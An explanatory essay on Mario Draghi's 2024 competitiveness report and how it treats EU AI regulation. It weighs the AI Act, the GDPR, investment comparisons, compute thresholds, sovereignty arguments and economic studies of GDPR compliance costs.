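# Mario Draghi's 2024 competitiveness report and its critique of EU AI regulation

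## Mario Draghi, his report and the EU rules it criticises

*The future of European competitiveness* (2024), better known as the Draghi report, is a study of the European Union's economy by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former prime minister of Italy. Draghi wrote it at the request of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and runs the Union's daily business. Most of the report concerns energy, defence, trade, finance and skills. A modest share covers AI, which Draghi treats as a chance for Europe to catch up with the United States. He partly blames EU rules for Europe's weak position, including the 2024 AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data.

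### The author and his commission

Draghi is an economist and central banker. He took his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1977 and taught economics at Italian universities. According to the Group of Thirty's *Mario Draghi*, a short biography from an association of senior financial figures, he was governor of the Bank of Italy from 2006 to 2011 and president of the European Central Bank (ECB) from 2011 to 2019. In July 2012, when investors feared that the euro might break up, he said that the ECB would do "whatever it takes" to preserve it. Borrowing costs in Spain and Italy fell, and many policymakers still credit the remark with saving the currency. He then led a government of national unity in Italy from February 2021 to October 2022. This record is why EU officials listen to him. But his expertise is in money, banking and public finance. Nothing in his career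 makes him an authority on how AI systems work or what it costs a start-up to comply with a technical regulation, so his claims on those points are only as strong as the evidence for them.

In *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen (2023) told the European Parliament on 13 September 2023 that she had asked Draghi for the report. Borrowing his most famous words, she promised that Europe would do "whatever it takes" to keep its competitive edge. She then quoted a warning from hundreds of AI developers and academics that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and she pressed for adoption of the AI Act as soon as possible. She also called the Act "pro-innovation", so she evidently saw no conflict between regulating AI and keeping Europe competitive.

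Draghi agreed to write the report on the condition that it would make a real difference, and he had no interest in writing another academic paper, von der Leyen (2025) recalled in *Opening keynote speech by President von der Leyen*. On 9 September 2024, he handed her a 400-page document in Brussels with some 170 recommendations, according to Agence Europe's *Mario Draghi calls for greater focus on competitiveness objectives in EU budget*.

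The report is not binding, and the European Commission's official web page about it, *The future of European competitiveness*, presents it as Draghi's "personal vision". At the launch, von der Leyen said the work had informed her political guidelines for 2024–2029, according to *Draghi Report makes wide ranging recommendations to boost European competitiveness*, a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer. A year later she told a conference that every member state and the European Parliament had endorsed the report. Such an endorsement commits a government to very little, however, because it covers 170 recommendations at once.

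The report has two parts. Part A, "A competitiveness strategy for Europe", is shorter and makes the general case. Part B contains the detailed analysis and recommendations, with chapters on ten sectors, such as energy, cars and pharmaceuticals, and on policies that apply across sectors, such as innovation and skills. Readers often know only Part A. The think tank CEPS, for example, limited its first evaluation to that part. Part A mentions the AI Act and the GDPR only in passing. The fuller criticism of both laws is in Part B, mainly in the chapter on digitalisation and advanced technologies.

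### The argument, step by step

Draghi starts with the gap between the EU's economic output and that of the United States, which widened from slightly more than 15% in 2002 to 30% in 2023, measured at 2015 prices. Part of this reflects America's faster population growth. The gap in output per person, adjusted for price differences between the two economies, grew much less, from 31% to 34%. Draghi attributes about 70% of that per-person gap to lower productivity, meaning output per hour or per worker. European labour productivity rose from 22% of the American level in 1945 to 95% in 1995 but has since fallen below 80%.

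Europe can also no longer count on a growing workforce. Draghi cites projections that by 2040 it will be shrinking by close to two million workers a year. If productivity keeps growing at 0.7% a year, its average rate since 2015, that would be just enough to keep total output constant until 2050. He thinks the EU could not then pay for its welfare states, climate targets and defence all at once.

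Draghi argues that European productivity fell behind because Europe missed the first digital revolution, which the internet set off in the mid-1990s. Europe produced few large technology companies, and its other industries were slow to adopt the new tools. His main evidence is that, excluding the technology sector, European productivity growth over the past twenty years was broadly level with American growth. From 2000 to 2019, productivity without technology grew 0.6% a year in ten EU countries and 0.8% in the United States, and the difference nearly disappears when the faster-growing countries outside that sample are included. *The future of European competitiveness* acknowledges that this calculation, if anything, understates the role of technology, because American banks and professional firms also became more productive by using it.

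Research spending follows the same pattern. Twenty years ago, car and drug companies spent the most in the United States. Software and hardware companies then took the lead, and digital companies later replaced them. In Europe, carmakers have been the top spenders throughout. Draghi describes a circle in which old industries attract the investment, so new ones do not emerge and the investment stays in the old ones.

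The report treats EU regulation as one of several causes of Europe's weak competitiveness. European universities patent inventions that nobody brings to market. Young companies that want to grow face 27 national systems of tax, company law and procurement, and many of them leave. Of the 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of a billion dollars, 40 moved their headquarters abroad. Draghi also complains that too many EU technology laws dictate how companies must behave before any harm has occurred. These are called ex ante rules. Under ex post rules, the authorities step in after harm or risk has appeared.

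It was already a little unclear in September 2024 how much Draghi wanted to change the rules. Draghi (2024) said in *Address by Mr. Draghi*, his speech presenting the report to the European Parliament, that removing regulatory hurdles for start-ups was "not about deregulation" but about balancing caution against innovation and applying the rules consistently across Europe. He also said that Europe needed to stop trying to restrain AI and learn how to benefit from it. A legislator could take the first remark as a request for clearer guidance and the second as a request to rewrite the AI Act.

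AI comes next in Draghi's argument because he thinks it reopens a technology race that Europe had lost. He more or less gives up on cloud computing, where American companies are too far ahead, but sees an opening in AI, chiefly in applying it to industries where Europe is already strong, such as cars, pharmaceuticals and energy. This is the weakest part of his argument. Draghi concedes that estimates of AI's effect on the productivity of whole economies are still uncertain, so the case for AI as Europe's rescue rests on promising uses in single industries and on what happened with the internet.

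Draghi estimates that all of this would require at least €750–800 billion of extra public and private investment a year, or 4.4–4.7% of the EU's output in 2023. Total investment would have to rise from about 22% of output to about 27%, a level last seen in the 1960s and 70s. By comparison, the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme that helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War, came to 1–2% of output a year.

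The sum covers more than catching up in technology, though people often quote it as if that were all it would pay for. Chatham House's *Mario Draghi’s competitiveness report sets a political test for the EU* (2024) notes that as much as €450 billion of it would go to the energy transition. Draghi told the Parliament that Commission staff had added up what the EU's existing commitments on climate, defence, research and digital networks would require.

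Simulations by the Commission and the International Monetary Fund suggest that an investment increase of this size would raise output by around 6% within 15 years. They also suggest that private investors, who have historically provided about four-fifths of European investment, would not provide their share without public help. Draghi therefore wants some joint EU borrowing for projects such as power grids, defence procurement and breakthrough research. He told the Parliament that worries about such debt were legitimate.

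### The AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law three years later. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a few practices, including social scoring and building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet. Some other uses carry only transparency duties. Chatbot users must be able to know they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled. Most software that uses AI, such as spam filters and video games, falls into neither group and faces no substantial new duties.

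Most of the law's requirements concern high-risk AI systems. These are systems used in sensitive areas that the law lists, including hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control, or built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery.

Before a company can sell software for ranking job applicants, for example, it must set up a process for finding and reducing risks, check its training data for errors and bias, write technical documentation, and make sure the system keeps logs and a person can oversee and overrule it. It must also test the system for accuracy and security, formally assess whether it meets the requirements (in this case the company can do that itself), and register it in an EU database. The employer who buys the software also has duties, such as monitoring how it works and telling applicants about it. A large company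 that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and similar products. The Parliament and the member states added these duties to the Commission's 2021 proposal during the negotiations. Developers must document their models, give information to the companies that build on them, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk" under the Act. A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its developer must also test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

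The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to apply in stages. The EU has since changed part of this timetable.

| Original date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including those for high-risk systems in the listed areas |
| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

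Draghi delivered his report less than six weeks after the AI Act entered into force, before companies had to meet any of its requirements. Enforcement of the Act therefore did not cause whatever lead American AI companies had by then. Some firms may have held back investment because they expected the law, and the Act may widen the gap later.

### The GDPR

The GDPR, by contrast, had applied for more than six years by September 2024, long enough for its effects to show. It covers any information about an identifiable person. This includes much of the data AI developers train on, because text and images collected from the web are full of names, faces and opinions.

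An organisation that uses personal data needs one of six legal grounds. Consent is the best known, but developers who train on web data cannot ask everyone who ever posted on a public website. They therefore tend to rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their own purposes against the rights of the people concerned. The outcome is hard to predict. Using data about health, religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation requires a further, stricter justification.

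Several other rules are hard to reconcile with machine learning. A company that collected data for one purpose may not freely reuse it for an incompatible one, so old hospital or bank records are not automatically available for training. The company should also use no more data than it needs, but AI models generally improve with more. People can ask for a copy of their data, object to its use or demand its deletion, but removing one person's data from a model already trained on it is technically hard. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

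National authorities enforce the GDPR, and member states can add their own conditions on some matters, including health and research data. In Part A, Draghi complains that the GDPR allows the use of patient data for medical research, but member states have taken up this option unevenly, and drug companies cannot access much of the data that exists.

### What Draghi's own government did about AI

Draghi was prime minister for the first year and a half of the AI Act negotiations, and his government adopted an AI plan in November 2021. Decode39's *Draghi’s strategy for Italy’s AI* reported that he told the Italian Senate the plan would be the framework for improving the country's competitive position. The Italian Government's *Strategic Programme on Artificial Intelligence 2022-2024* (2021) set out 24 policies for training and attracting researchers, funding research, and spreading AI in companies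 and public offices, with measures such as more doctoral places and tax credits for hiring technical staff. It hardly treated regulation as an obstacle. The barriers it listed for Italian companies were high costs, missing public funding and a shortage of specialists, and it committed the government to aligning Italy with the proposed AI Act and helping firms certify their riskier products under it. The one exception was a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies could test products under supervision with a temporary exemption from existing rules. Three ministries wrote the programme, so it is weak evidence of Draghi's own views. In July 2024, under his successor Giorgia Meloni, the *Italian strategy for artificial intelligence 2024-2026* (2024), published by Italy's digital agency AgID, replaced it.

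## Comparative figures: Europe's position in AI and what Draghi would build

Most of Draghi's figures on AI come from one chapter of Part B, on computing and AI. Europe trails both the United States and China on nearly every measure in it. The table gives the main comparisons from *The future of European competitiveness* and a newer count of foundation models, the large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses. Draghi gave that 2024 count in a Brussels speech in September 2025, according to Particle News' *Draghi warns EU is falling further behind*.

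| Measure | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of foundation models developed since 2017 | not stated | 73% | 15% |
| Large foundation models produced in 2024 | 3 | 40 | 15 |
| Venture capital invested in AI, 2023 | $8 billion | $68 billion | $15 billion |
| Share of world funding for top AI start-ups | 6% | 61% | 17% |
| Share of research spending by leading software and internet companies | 7% | 71% | 15% |
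| Computing and IT graduates per million people | 203 | 335 | not stated |

The 73% figure was already old when Draghi published it, since it comes from a 2023 feasibility study on large AI models for Germany. The 2024 count is newer but just as crude, because it gives a modest model the same weight as the best in the world. Of its 58 models, 69% are American and 26% Chinese. The two counts may define a large model differently, but together they suggest that China has gained ground while Europe has stayed marginal. Europe's one notable developer of large language models is the French company Mistral, which is still much smaller than the American and Chinese leaders, according to Fortune's *There’s more to life than LLMs, or why Europe needn’t fall behind* (2025).

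Draghi also reports that only 11% of EU companies use AI, against an official target of 75% by 2030. He took the figure from a 2023 Commission document and gave no American or Chinese equivalent, so readers cannot use it to compare Europe with its rivals. The figure is also out of date. In Fortune (2026), Tanuja Randery, who runs Amazon's cloud business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, put the share at over half. But Amazon sells AI services, and the two figures probably rest on different definitions of use, so they are not reliable evidence of a fivefold rise. Adoption also depends on much besides the law. OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* lists outdated computer systems and poor broadband among the obstacles, as well as overlapping rules.

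In cloud computing, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 65% of an EU market worth about €87 billion in 2022. European providers' share had fallen below 16% by 2021, and the largest of them, Deutsche Telekom, had 2%. Draghi expects the gap to widen because larger providers have an advantage and because land and electricity cost more in Europe. The same three companies also hold about 65% of the world market, as he notes in a passage that Kroet (2024) quoted for Euronews, so European rules can hardly explain why European customers choose them. The rules may still have kept a European rival from growing.

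### What explains the gap

Strict rules could produce gaps like these, but so could scarce capital, a small pool of engineers, expensive electricity or a late start. The figures alone cannot show which was the cause.

Draghi gives regulation a fairly small part in his explanation. He writes that America's strong position in AI is "mostly due to the scale of cloud hyperscalers" (very large cloud companies) and to the availability of venture capital. He turns to the GDPR and the AI Act only at the end, and cautiously. He writes that their complexity "can undermine" AI development in Europe, and that inconsistencies between them create a risk that European companies will miss out on early innovations.

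Draghi then names three weak points that hold Europe back in AI, cloud and quantum computing. One is capital. Europe has few large pension funds that could invest in young companies, its capital markets are still largely national, and its financial regulation, which is separate from AI law, limits how much capital is available for innovation. Another is skills. Europe produces fewer technical graduates per head than the United States, and many of the best leave for higher salaries. The third is access to a large single market. Here Draghi complains that digital rules differ between member states. A single law, even a strict one, would solve that problem if every country applied it in the same way.

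Regulation does not necessarily explain the gap in venture capital. In 2023, venture capital investors put 8.5 times as much into AI in the United States as in the EU. Relative to economic output, the ratio is still about six to one, based on Draghi's calculation that EU output is 30% below America's. The AI Act was not yet law in 2023, although the GDPR was.

But the same chapter has figures on quantum computing that allow a useful comparison, which Draghi does not make. American quantum companies attract 50% of the world's private funding in the field and European ones 5%, although the GDPR and the AI Act have little bearing on building a quantum computer. Private money is scarce even though Europe has more quantum specialists than anywhere else in the world and, with €7 billion allocated, more public funding than anywhere except China. Quantum computing is a small field in which a few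 big deals can shift the shares, so the comparison is weak evidence by itself. Still, if the shortage is at least as bad where the two laws hardly matter, the more likely cause is European finance in general, and regulation could at most be making it worse.

Chinese AI companies received nearly twice as much venture capital as European ones, even though China's government controls online content far more tightly than the EU does.

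### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

Draghi proposes a new law, an "EU Cloud and AI Development Act". Only one of its seven parts is mainly about easing existing rules. That part would align regulatory sandboxes across countries, simplify the GDPR and review AI rules about every three years. Most of the others concern building things, pooling data and buying cloud services jointly.

Draghi's plan builds on Europe's strength in public supercomputers. EuroHPC, the joint EU programme that buys and runs them, had three in the world's top ten, in Finland, Italy and Spain. Scientists have been their main users. Draghi wants to add capacity for training AI models, and later for adapting and running them, and to link the public machines with private ones so that developers can use both.

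Small companies could compete for free time on these machines, and the winners would give the public computing centre share options, royalties or dividends in return. The centre would spend the proceeds on more capacity. This is a sensible way around the shortage of venture capital, because a start-up that does not pay for computing needs to raise less money. But public bodies would have to pick promising AI companies, and the returns would be small unless a few of those companies did very well. The machines would also not make Europe independent, since Draghi concedes that its AI industry relies on chips from the American company Nvidia.

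Draghi would concentrate on vertical AI, or AI built for one industry. He lists ten fields: cars, advanced manufacturing and robotics, energy, telecoms, agriculture, aerospace, defence, environmental forecasting, pharmaceuticals and healthcare. He gives the example of a manufacturer that wants to know whether its factory could make a new product. To answer this with AI, it needs a digital replica of the factory, its robots and its processes, with an AI system running on top. AI developers, research institutes and the manufacturer each have part of what is needed, and he thinks none of them will start unless someone coordinates them.

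Draghi proposes a "CERN-like AI incubator", modelled on the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries fund jointly. Laboratories for each industry would develop small, specialised models. Teams would then turn the results into products through public competitions, with some teams eliminated at each stage and more money going to those that remain.

All of this depends on companies contributing their data for nothing. Draghi offers them protection from competition law, which might otherwise treat such sharing as collusion, and a secure place to work with the data. That deals with the legal risk. It does not give a carmaker with excellent driving data much reason to share it with other carmakers, and I would expect the plan to struggle there. <br>

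Draghi wants a single EU policy for public authorities' purchases of cloud services, with security and encryption under European control. A European provider that met the rules could sell in every member state, and governments could no longer add their own requirements. He also wants authorities to pre-approve data intermediaries, which are brokers that help companies share data. An EU "Data Ombudsman" could assure the brokers' customers that the arrangement is legal.

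The Commission has since adopted the name and some of the content. It was still designing the law in September 2025, according to Meyers's paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness?* (2025). A year later it had put forward a proposal that sorts cloud uses by how sensitive they are. The Parliament and the member states must agree on a text before the proposal can become law.

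### From growth to sovereignty

Since 2025 Draghi has increasingly argued for public investment in AI. Opening the academic year at the Politecnico di Milano in December 2025, he said Europe had "progressively erected barriers to innovation and its adoption" and risked stagnation, according to Tremolada's *Europe risks stagnation if it does not focus on artificial intelligence*. This diagnosis is blunter than the one in Part B, but his evidence on AI was the same count of 40, 15 and 3 models. Tremolada blamed a chronic shortage of capital and computing power for Europe's failure to turn research into competitive models.

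Draghi made a fuller case in the *Financial Times* on 11 September 2026. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Draghi* reported that he cited European Central Bank scenarios in which rapid AI adoption adds 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. This is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, and Europe has had hardly any of it since 2022.

Over ten years that comes to 3% or 4%. *Lagarde in Wien* (Ecker, 2026) reports that Christine Lagarde, Draghi's successor at the ECB, gave the same upper figure in Vienna a few days later. Such a gain would be well worth having but small next to the gap that worries Draghi. By a rough calculation, a 4% gain would lift European labour productivity from just under 80% of the American level to about 83%, and only if American companies gained nothing from AI in the meantime.

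The scenarios also concern the use of AI, and a European company can use an American model, so Draghi needs a second argument for building anything in Europe. He appeals to sovereignty, writing that once an economy runs on AI, losing access to it would be as catastrophic as exclusion from the American financial system. *不足5%！欧洲AI算力全球占比悬殊，德拉吉呼吁欧洲大规模建设AI数据中心* (冯, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports his warning that a future US government might offer access to the best models only if the EU changed its digital rules or dropped digital taxes.

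Draghi admits that Europe's AI laboratories cannot match American and Chinese spending and that Europe is far behind in producing advanced chips. But he thinks Europe can still control its data, which includes decades of health records, official statistics and machine-readable data from highly automated factories. To keep that control, Europe must store and process the data on its own territory, which requires large data centres.

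The EU has less than 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, while the United States has 75%. Demand for ordinary data centres already exceeds supply by about 3 gigawatts, and the shortfall could reach 14 gigawatts by 2030, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. A data centre takes 24 months to build in the United States and 42 in Germany, mainly because permits and grid connections take longer. Electricity prices can make building and running a data centre in Europe at least twice as expensive as in China, though in Sweden the difference is only about a tenth.

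Draghi thinks the bigger obstacle is scattered demand. Investors will pay for a data centre only if customers sign long contracts. American cloud companies and AI laboratories sign them, but European companies are unsure how fast they will adopt AI and tend to buy computing a year at a time. Nscale, which runs AI data centres in Europe, therefore sells most of its capacity to American buyers. Draghi wants large European companies to combine their orders. The chip-equipment maker ASML, the consultancy Capgemini and the travel-technology company Amadeus have already helped by committing to buy computing from Mistral for several years, as 冯 reported. To win over local opponents of data centres, Draghi would require clean power, make operators pay for the strain they put on the grid, and share the proceeds through local budgets or lower energy bills.

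Some of these obstacles are regulatory, such as slow permits, which can delay a data centre by more than a year. But they concern planning and electricity networks, so relaxing the AI Act would not address them.

In Zurich on 1 October 2026, Draghi called on the EU to invest €100 billion in AI, according to Adnkronos' *Draghi* (2026). He argued that secure computing capacity benefits all Europeans, but that there is too little of it when each country acts alone. Raising the EU's share of world capacity to 15% by 2030 would cost 1.3 trillion, according to one of the agency reports in Dagospia's *Mario Draghi dà un'altra sveglia all'Europa, ma i leaderini Ue sonnecchiano* (2026).

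The economist Philippe Aghion, the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager and others had proposed the same 15% target two weeks earlier. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* that Europe would have to triple its share while the world total kept growing. The €100 billion is presumably public money meant to attract the rest, in which case private investors would have to provide more than nine-tenths, which is a lot to ask. In the same lecture, Draghi said that large European companies earn about a fifth less on their capital than American ones. He wants to complete the single market and join up Europe's capital markets partly to raise those returns.

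### Does sovereignty slow adoption?

This programme's aims of adopting AI quickly and favouring European suppliers are in tension. If Europe mainly needs to use AI quickly, it should buy the best and cheapest services, most of which are American. Meyers argues that favouring European suppliers can discourage companies from adopting new technology at all. His main example is Gaia-X, a European cloud project that aimed to reduce dependence on foreign providers but did not build a sustainable business. Draghi's 2024 report also called the results of Gaia-X and similar alliances "minimal so far".

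Meyers adds that a complete set of European alternatives, from networks and data centres to AI models and software, would cost €300 billion even by its supporters' estimate, while the Commission's planned competitiveness fund had about €55 billion for digital projects. He would support European suppliers in a few sensitive areas, pursue a lead in emerging technologies, and require foreign providers to reduce the risk of services being cut off. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported the project behind his paper, and Amazon and Microsoft have an obvious interest in keeping Europe open to foreign cloud companies. However, the argument does not depend on their word, since Draghi himself reports that Amazon charges 15% more in Germany for its "sovereign cloud", which it runs in Europe with extra safeguards, than for its standard service.

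Draghi responds that European control is needed only for the most sensitive uses. American companies could supply most of the capacity through sovereign clouds located in Europe. He also warns that without enough data centres in Europe, companies that have to keep their data there may give up on AI altogether, a risk the Commission recognised in its impact assessment for the Cloud and AI Development Act.

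This would keep the cost of sovereignty down, provided that governments apply the label "most sensitive" narrowly. But it leaves Europe exposed to much of the danger Draghi describes. American companies would still own most of the capacity, and in 2024 he called sovereign clouds only the "second-best available option" because the underlying technology remains foreign. If the US government restricted access to the best models, European data centres would help little beyond keeping European data in Europe and letting companies run whatever models they still had.

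## Legal analysis, cost studies and surveys: does regulation hold back European AI?

To show how much of Europe's lag in AI comes from its rules, Draghi relies on legal argument, counts of laws, studies of what the GDPR costs companies, and business surveys. Comparative figures cannot show this. Nearly all of his evidence concerns the GDPR or regulation in general rather than the AI Act.

### The criticism and the remedies

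Draghi calls the ambitions of the GDPR and the AI Act "commendable", but he objects to their complexity, the overlaps between them, and the uneven way member states apply and enforce the GDPR. He thinks these problems could make it harder for Europeans to develop AI.

Draghi argues that because a few winners already take most of the AI market, the EU faces an "unavoidable trade-off" between stronger ex ante safeguards for rights and product safety and lighter rules that promote investment. But in the same sentence he says the lighter rules should come "without lowering consumer standards". If that is possible, the trade-off is at least partly avoidable. He is complaining both that the rules are messy, which Europe could fix without reducing protection, and that they are too strict, which it could fix only by giving up some protection.

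Draghi's proposals mostly aim to make the rules simpler and more consistent. Coordinated sandboxes would let companies test AI products under similar conditions across the EU, and a review about every three years would keep AI rules up to date. The EU would also simplify the GDPR, especially for small companies, get national authorities to enforce it consistently, and remove its overlaps with the AI Act. In Part A, Draghi goes further and proposes exempting small companies from digital rules that only large companies can comply with. He does not propose repealing the GDPR or the AI Act.

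National governments cause much of the unevenness in EU data protection. The GDPR lets them set their own rules in 15 areas. For example, a child can consent to an online service's use of personal data at 13 in Sweden but only at 16 in Germany. Germany also has 16 data protection authorities, by Draghi's count. The member states resisted further harmonisation in December 2023, so it may be hard to achieve.

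### Where the two laws overlap

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide who gets a loan. If the system is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data the bank uses. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also required the bank to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights, including which groups it might harm and who would oversee it. The two assessments overlap considerably, and the bank may have to answer to different authorities for them. Legislators anticipated this and let the bank build on the first assessment when writing the second, which reduces the duplication but doesn't eliminate it.

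A harder conflict arises before the bank buys the system, when its developer tests whether it treats ethnic minorities unfairly. The developer may need to know the ethnicity of past applicants, which the GDPR generally forbids companies to use. The AI Act allows this use for high-risk systems, but only if the developer cannot detect the bias in another way and follows strict safeguards. The developer must judge whether its case qualifies, and a data protection authority may later disagree.

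A study for the European Parliament accepted that each of the EU's digital laws has a legitimate purpose and looked at their combined effect on European AI. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) recommends aligning the GDPR and the AI Act on risk management, data governance and responsibility at each stage of an AI system's life, while leaving the core of the GDPR alone. It also warns that several measures in the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package of amendments, could help large incumbents most, because they can more easily absorb repeated compliance assessments. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* likewise favours more precise rules over deregulation. Draghi's complaint about overlap is therefore well founded, but legal analysis cannot show how many products or companies Europe has lost because of it.

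### The compute threshold

In Part A, Draghi uses the AI Act as an example of ex ante regulation. He complains that it places extra requirements on general-purpose AI models above a set threshold of computing power, which some leading models already exceed.

He is right about that. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations. Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each token of text (a word or part of a word). Two of the six run the model and four work out how to adjust it. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

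6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the threshold. A developer that crosses it must notify the Commission and meet the Act's stricter duties for models with systemic risk. It may still train the model, sell it or give it away without a licence, and it can try to persuade the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

This example is a weak explanation for Europe's lag. The duties apply to anyone who offers such a model in the EU, including American companies, which had most of the models above the threshold in 2024. A training run of this size also costs tens of millions of dollars, so its developer is unlikely to be a struggling start-up. A better objection is that computing power is a crude measure of danger, and a fixed threshold will catch more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. But the Commission can change the threshold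 without a rewrite of the law.

### Counting laws and regulators

Draghi also writes that the EU has around 100 technology laws and over 270 regulators active in digital networks. A former member of the European Parliament cited both numbers on the blog Silicon Continent, then complained of "hundreds of regulators enforcing hundreds of laws".

The 100 laws come from an inventory by the think tank Bruegel, and an AI start-up will never have to comply with most of them. In a later policy brief, Bruegel lists the GDPR, the AI Act, the Data Act and two laws on online platforms among the most important. One of these, the Digital Markets Act, binds only a handful of very large companies. The inventory also includes laws that provide funding or set up infrastructure, such as the one behind EuroHPC, which Draghi wants to expand.

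Part B mentions the 270 regulators again in a passage about telecoms companies, which face different national rules on cybersecurity, wiretapping and emergency services. There are ten regulators per country on average. A start-up that sells AI software in several countries may well have to deal with several authorities, which is Draghi's underlying point, but far fewer than 270.

His comparison with the United States is worse. He writes that the EU passed around 13,000 acts from 2019 to 2024, while the United States enacted about 3,500 pieces of federal legislation and passed about 2,000 resolutions. The EU total breaks down as follows:

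| Kind of EU act | Number, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary legislative acts | 515 |
| Other legislative acts | 2,431 |
| Delegated acts | 954 |
| Implementing acts | 5,713 |
| Other acts | 3,442 |

Delegated and implementing acts, which mostly fill in technical details, make up half of Draghi's EU total. Their closest American equivalents are the roughly 3,000 rules that federal agencies issue each year, which his American figure leaves out. It also leaves out state legislation, though he notes that the EU figure excludes national laws too.

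If we count only legislative acts, the EU has fewer than the United States, 2,946 against about 3,500. Even that comparison is shaky, because Congress passes only a few hundred laws in each two-year term and the American figure probably includes bills that it folded into other bills. Draghi admits that the different political systems prevent a direct comparison, so he should not have made one.

### What the GDPR cost companies

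Economists can compare companies before and after the GDPR began to apply in May 2018. These comparisons are much better evidence than a count of laws, but Draghi uses them loosely.

Draghi puts the cost of compliance at up to €500,000 for small and medium-sized companies and up to €10 million for large ones. For the second figure, his footnote cites a survey in which 68% of large companies planned to spend between £1 million and £10 million. He used the top of that range, which reflects planned rather than actual spending. The same footnote gives an average of about €1.3 million for a company with 500 employees.

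In the *Financial Times* in February 2025, Draghi wrote that GDPR compliance had reduced the profits of small European technology companies by up to 12%. The figure probably comes from an early version of a study by the economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente. That version, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), covered 61 countries and 34 industries. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, reported Frey and Presidente's estimate that profits fell by about 12% at small IT companies and 4.6% at large ones. *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally*, their VoxEU summary of the early results, reported no significant effect on giants like Facebook, Apple and Google.

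The published version has a narrower sample and a much smaller headline result. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, followed 276,638 companies with patents in 31 countries from 2011 to 2020. They measured the exposure of each industry in each country by the share of its consumer sales that went to the EU, then checked whether companies in more exposed industries did worse once the GDPR applied. Profits fell by 2.1% at the more exposed technology companies while sales did not change, which suggests that the law raised costs without driving customers away. Smaller companies bore most of the burden. The effect faded after a year, as one would expect if the main cost was one-time spending on new systems.

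This study cannot support Draghi's sentence about European companies, because its published sample contains none. Frey and Presidente dropped them to avoid mistaking other shocks to the European economy for effects of the GDPR. European companies may have lost more, since more of their customers are European, but the published estimate does not show how much. Frey and Presidente also write that they "do not necessarily interpret" the link as causal. Their 2.1% figure is for the whole technology sector, not AI developers specifically, and their data end two years before ChatGPT was released.

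Draghi also said in September 2025 that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20%. The figure comes from *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024), which used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare EU companies with similar American ones before and after the law. The EU companies reduced their data storage by 26% and their data processing by 15% relative to the Americans, and Draghi's 2024 report cites both numbers. The economists then built a model of how companies combine data with computing, and used it to estimate how much more expensive data would have to become to produce such a fall. The 20% is therefore inferred from a model rather than observed in what companies paid.

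In the version revised in February 2026, Demirer and colleagues put the increase at 22%. They also estimate that it raised overall production costs by only 0.1–0.6%, because data plays a small part in production compared with computing. Draghi may not have had the second estimate when he spoke, but it makes the burden on firms look much smaller than the 22% figure alone would suggest.

His 2024 report has a related mistake. A footnote states that the "cost increase due to GDPR compliance" can reach 24% in software and averages 18% in manufacturing and services. MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer teaches, says these percentages are increases in the cost of data. Anyone who relied on the footnote would think the GDPR had made software almost a quarter more expensive to produce.

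These findings do not prove that the GDPR costs AI developers little. They use far more data than an ordinary manufacturer, so their costs may have risen by much more than 0.6%. But the fall in storage was partly the law's aim, since the law bars companies from keeping data they do not need. Demirer told MIT Sloan that the study "has nothing to say about [the GDPR's] benefits for consumers".

Draghi's case is strongest on start-ups. Silicon Continent summarises several studies of the GDPR he could have used. Jia, Jin and Wagman found that the number of monthly venture capital deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States after the GDPR took effect, and deals involving companies up to three years old fell by 30.3%. Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared and half as many new ones appeared. Johnson and colleagues found that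 websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers and that Google and Facebook gained market share.

This is probably because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A large company spreads it over millions of customers and already holds plenty of its own data, while a new one has neither advantage. Still, the venture capital study measures short-run effects, and some of the rise in market concentration faded with time. The surviving apps also became somewhat less intrusive, so some of those that vanished may have depended on data practices the law was meant to stop.

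### No results yet for the AI Act

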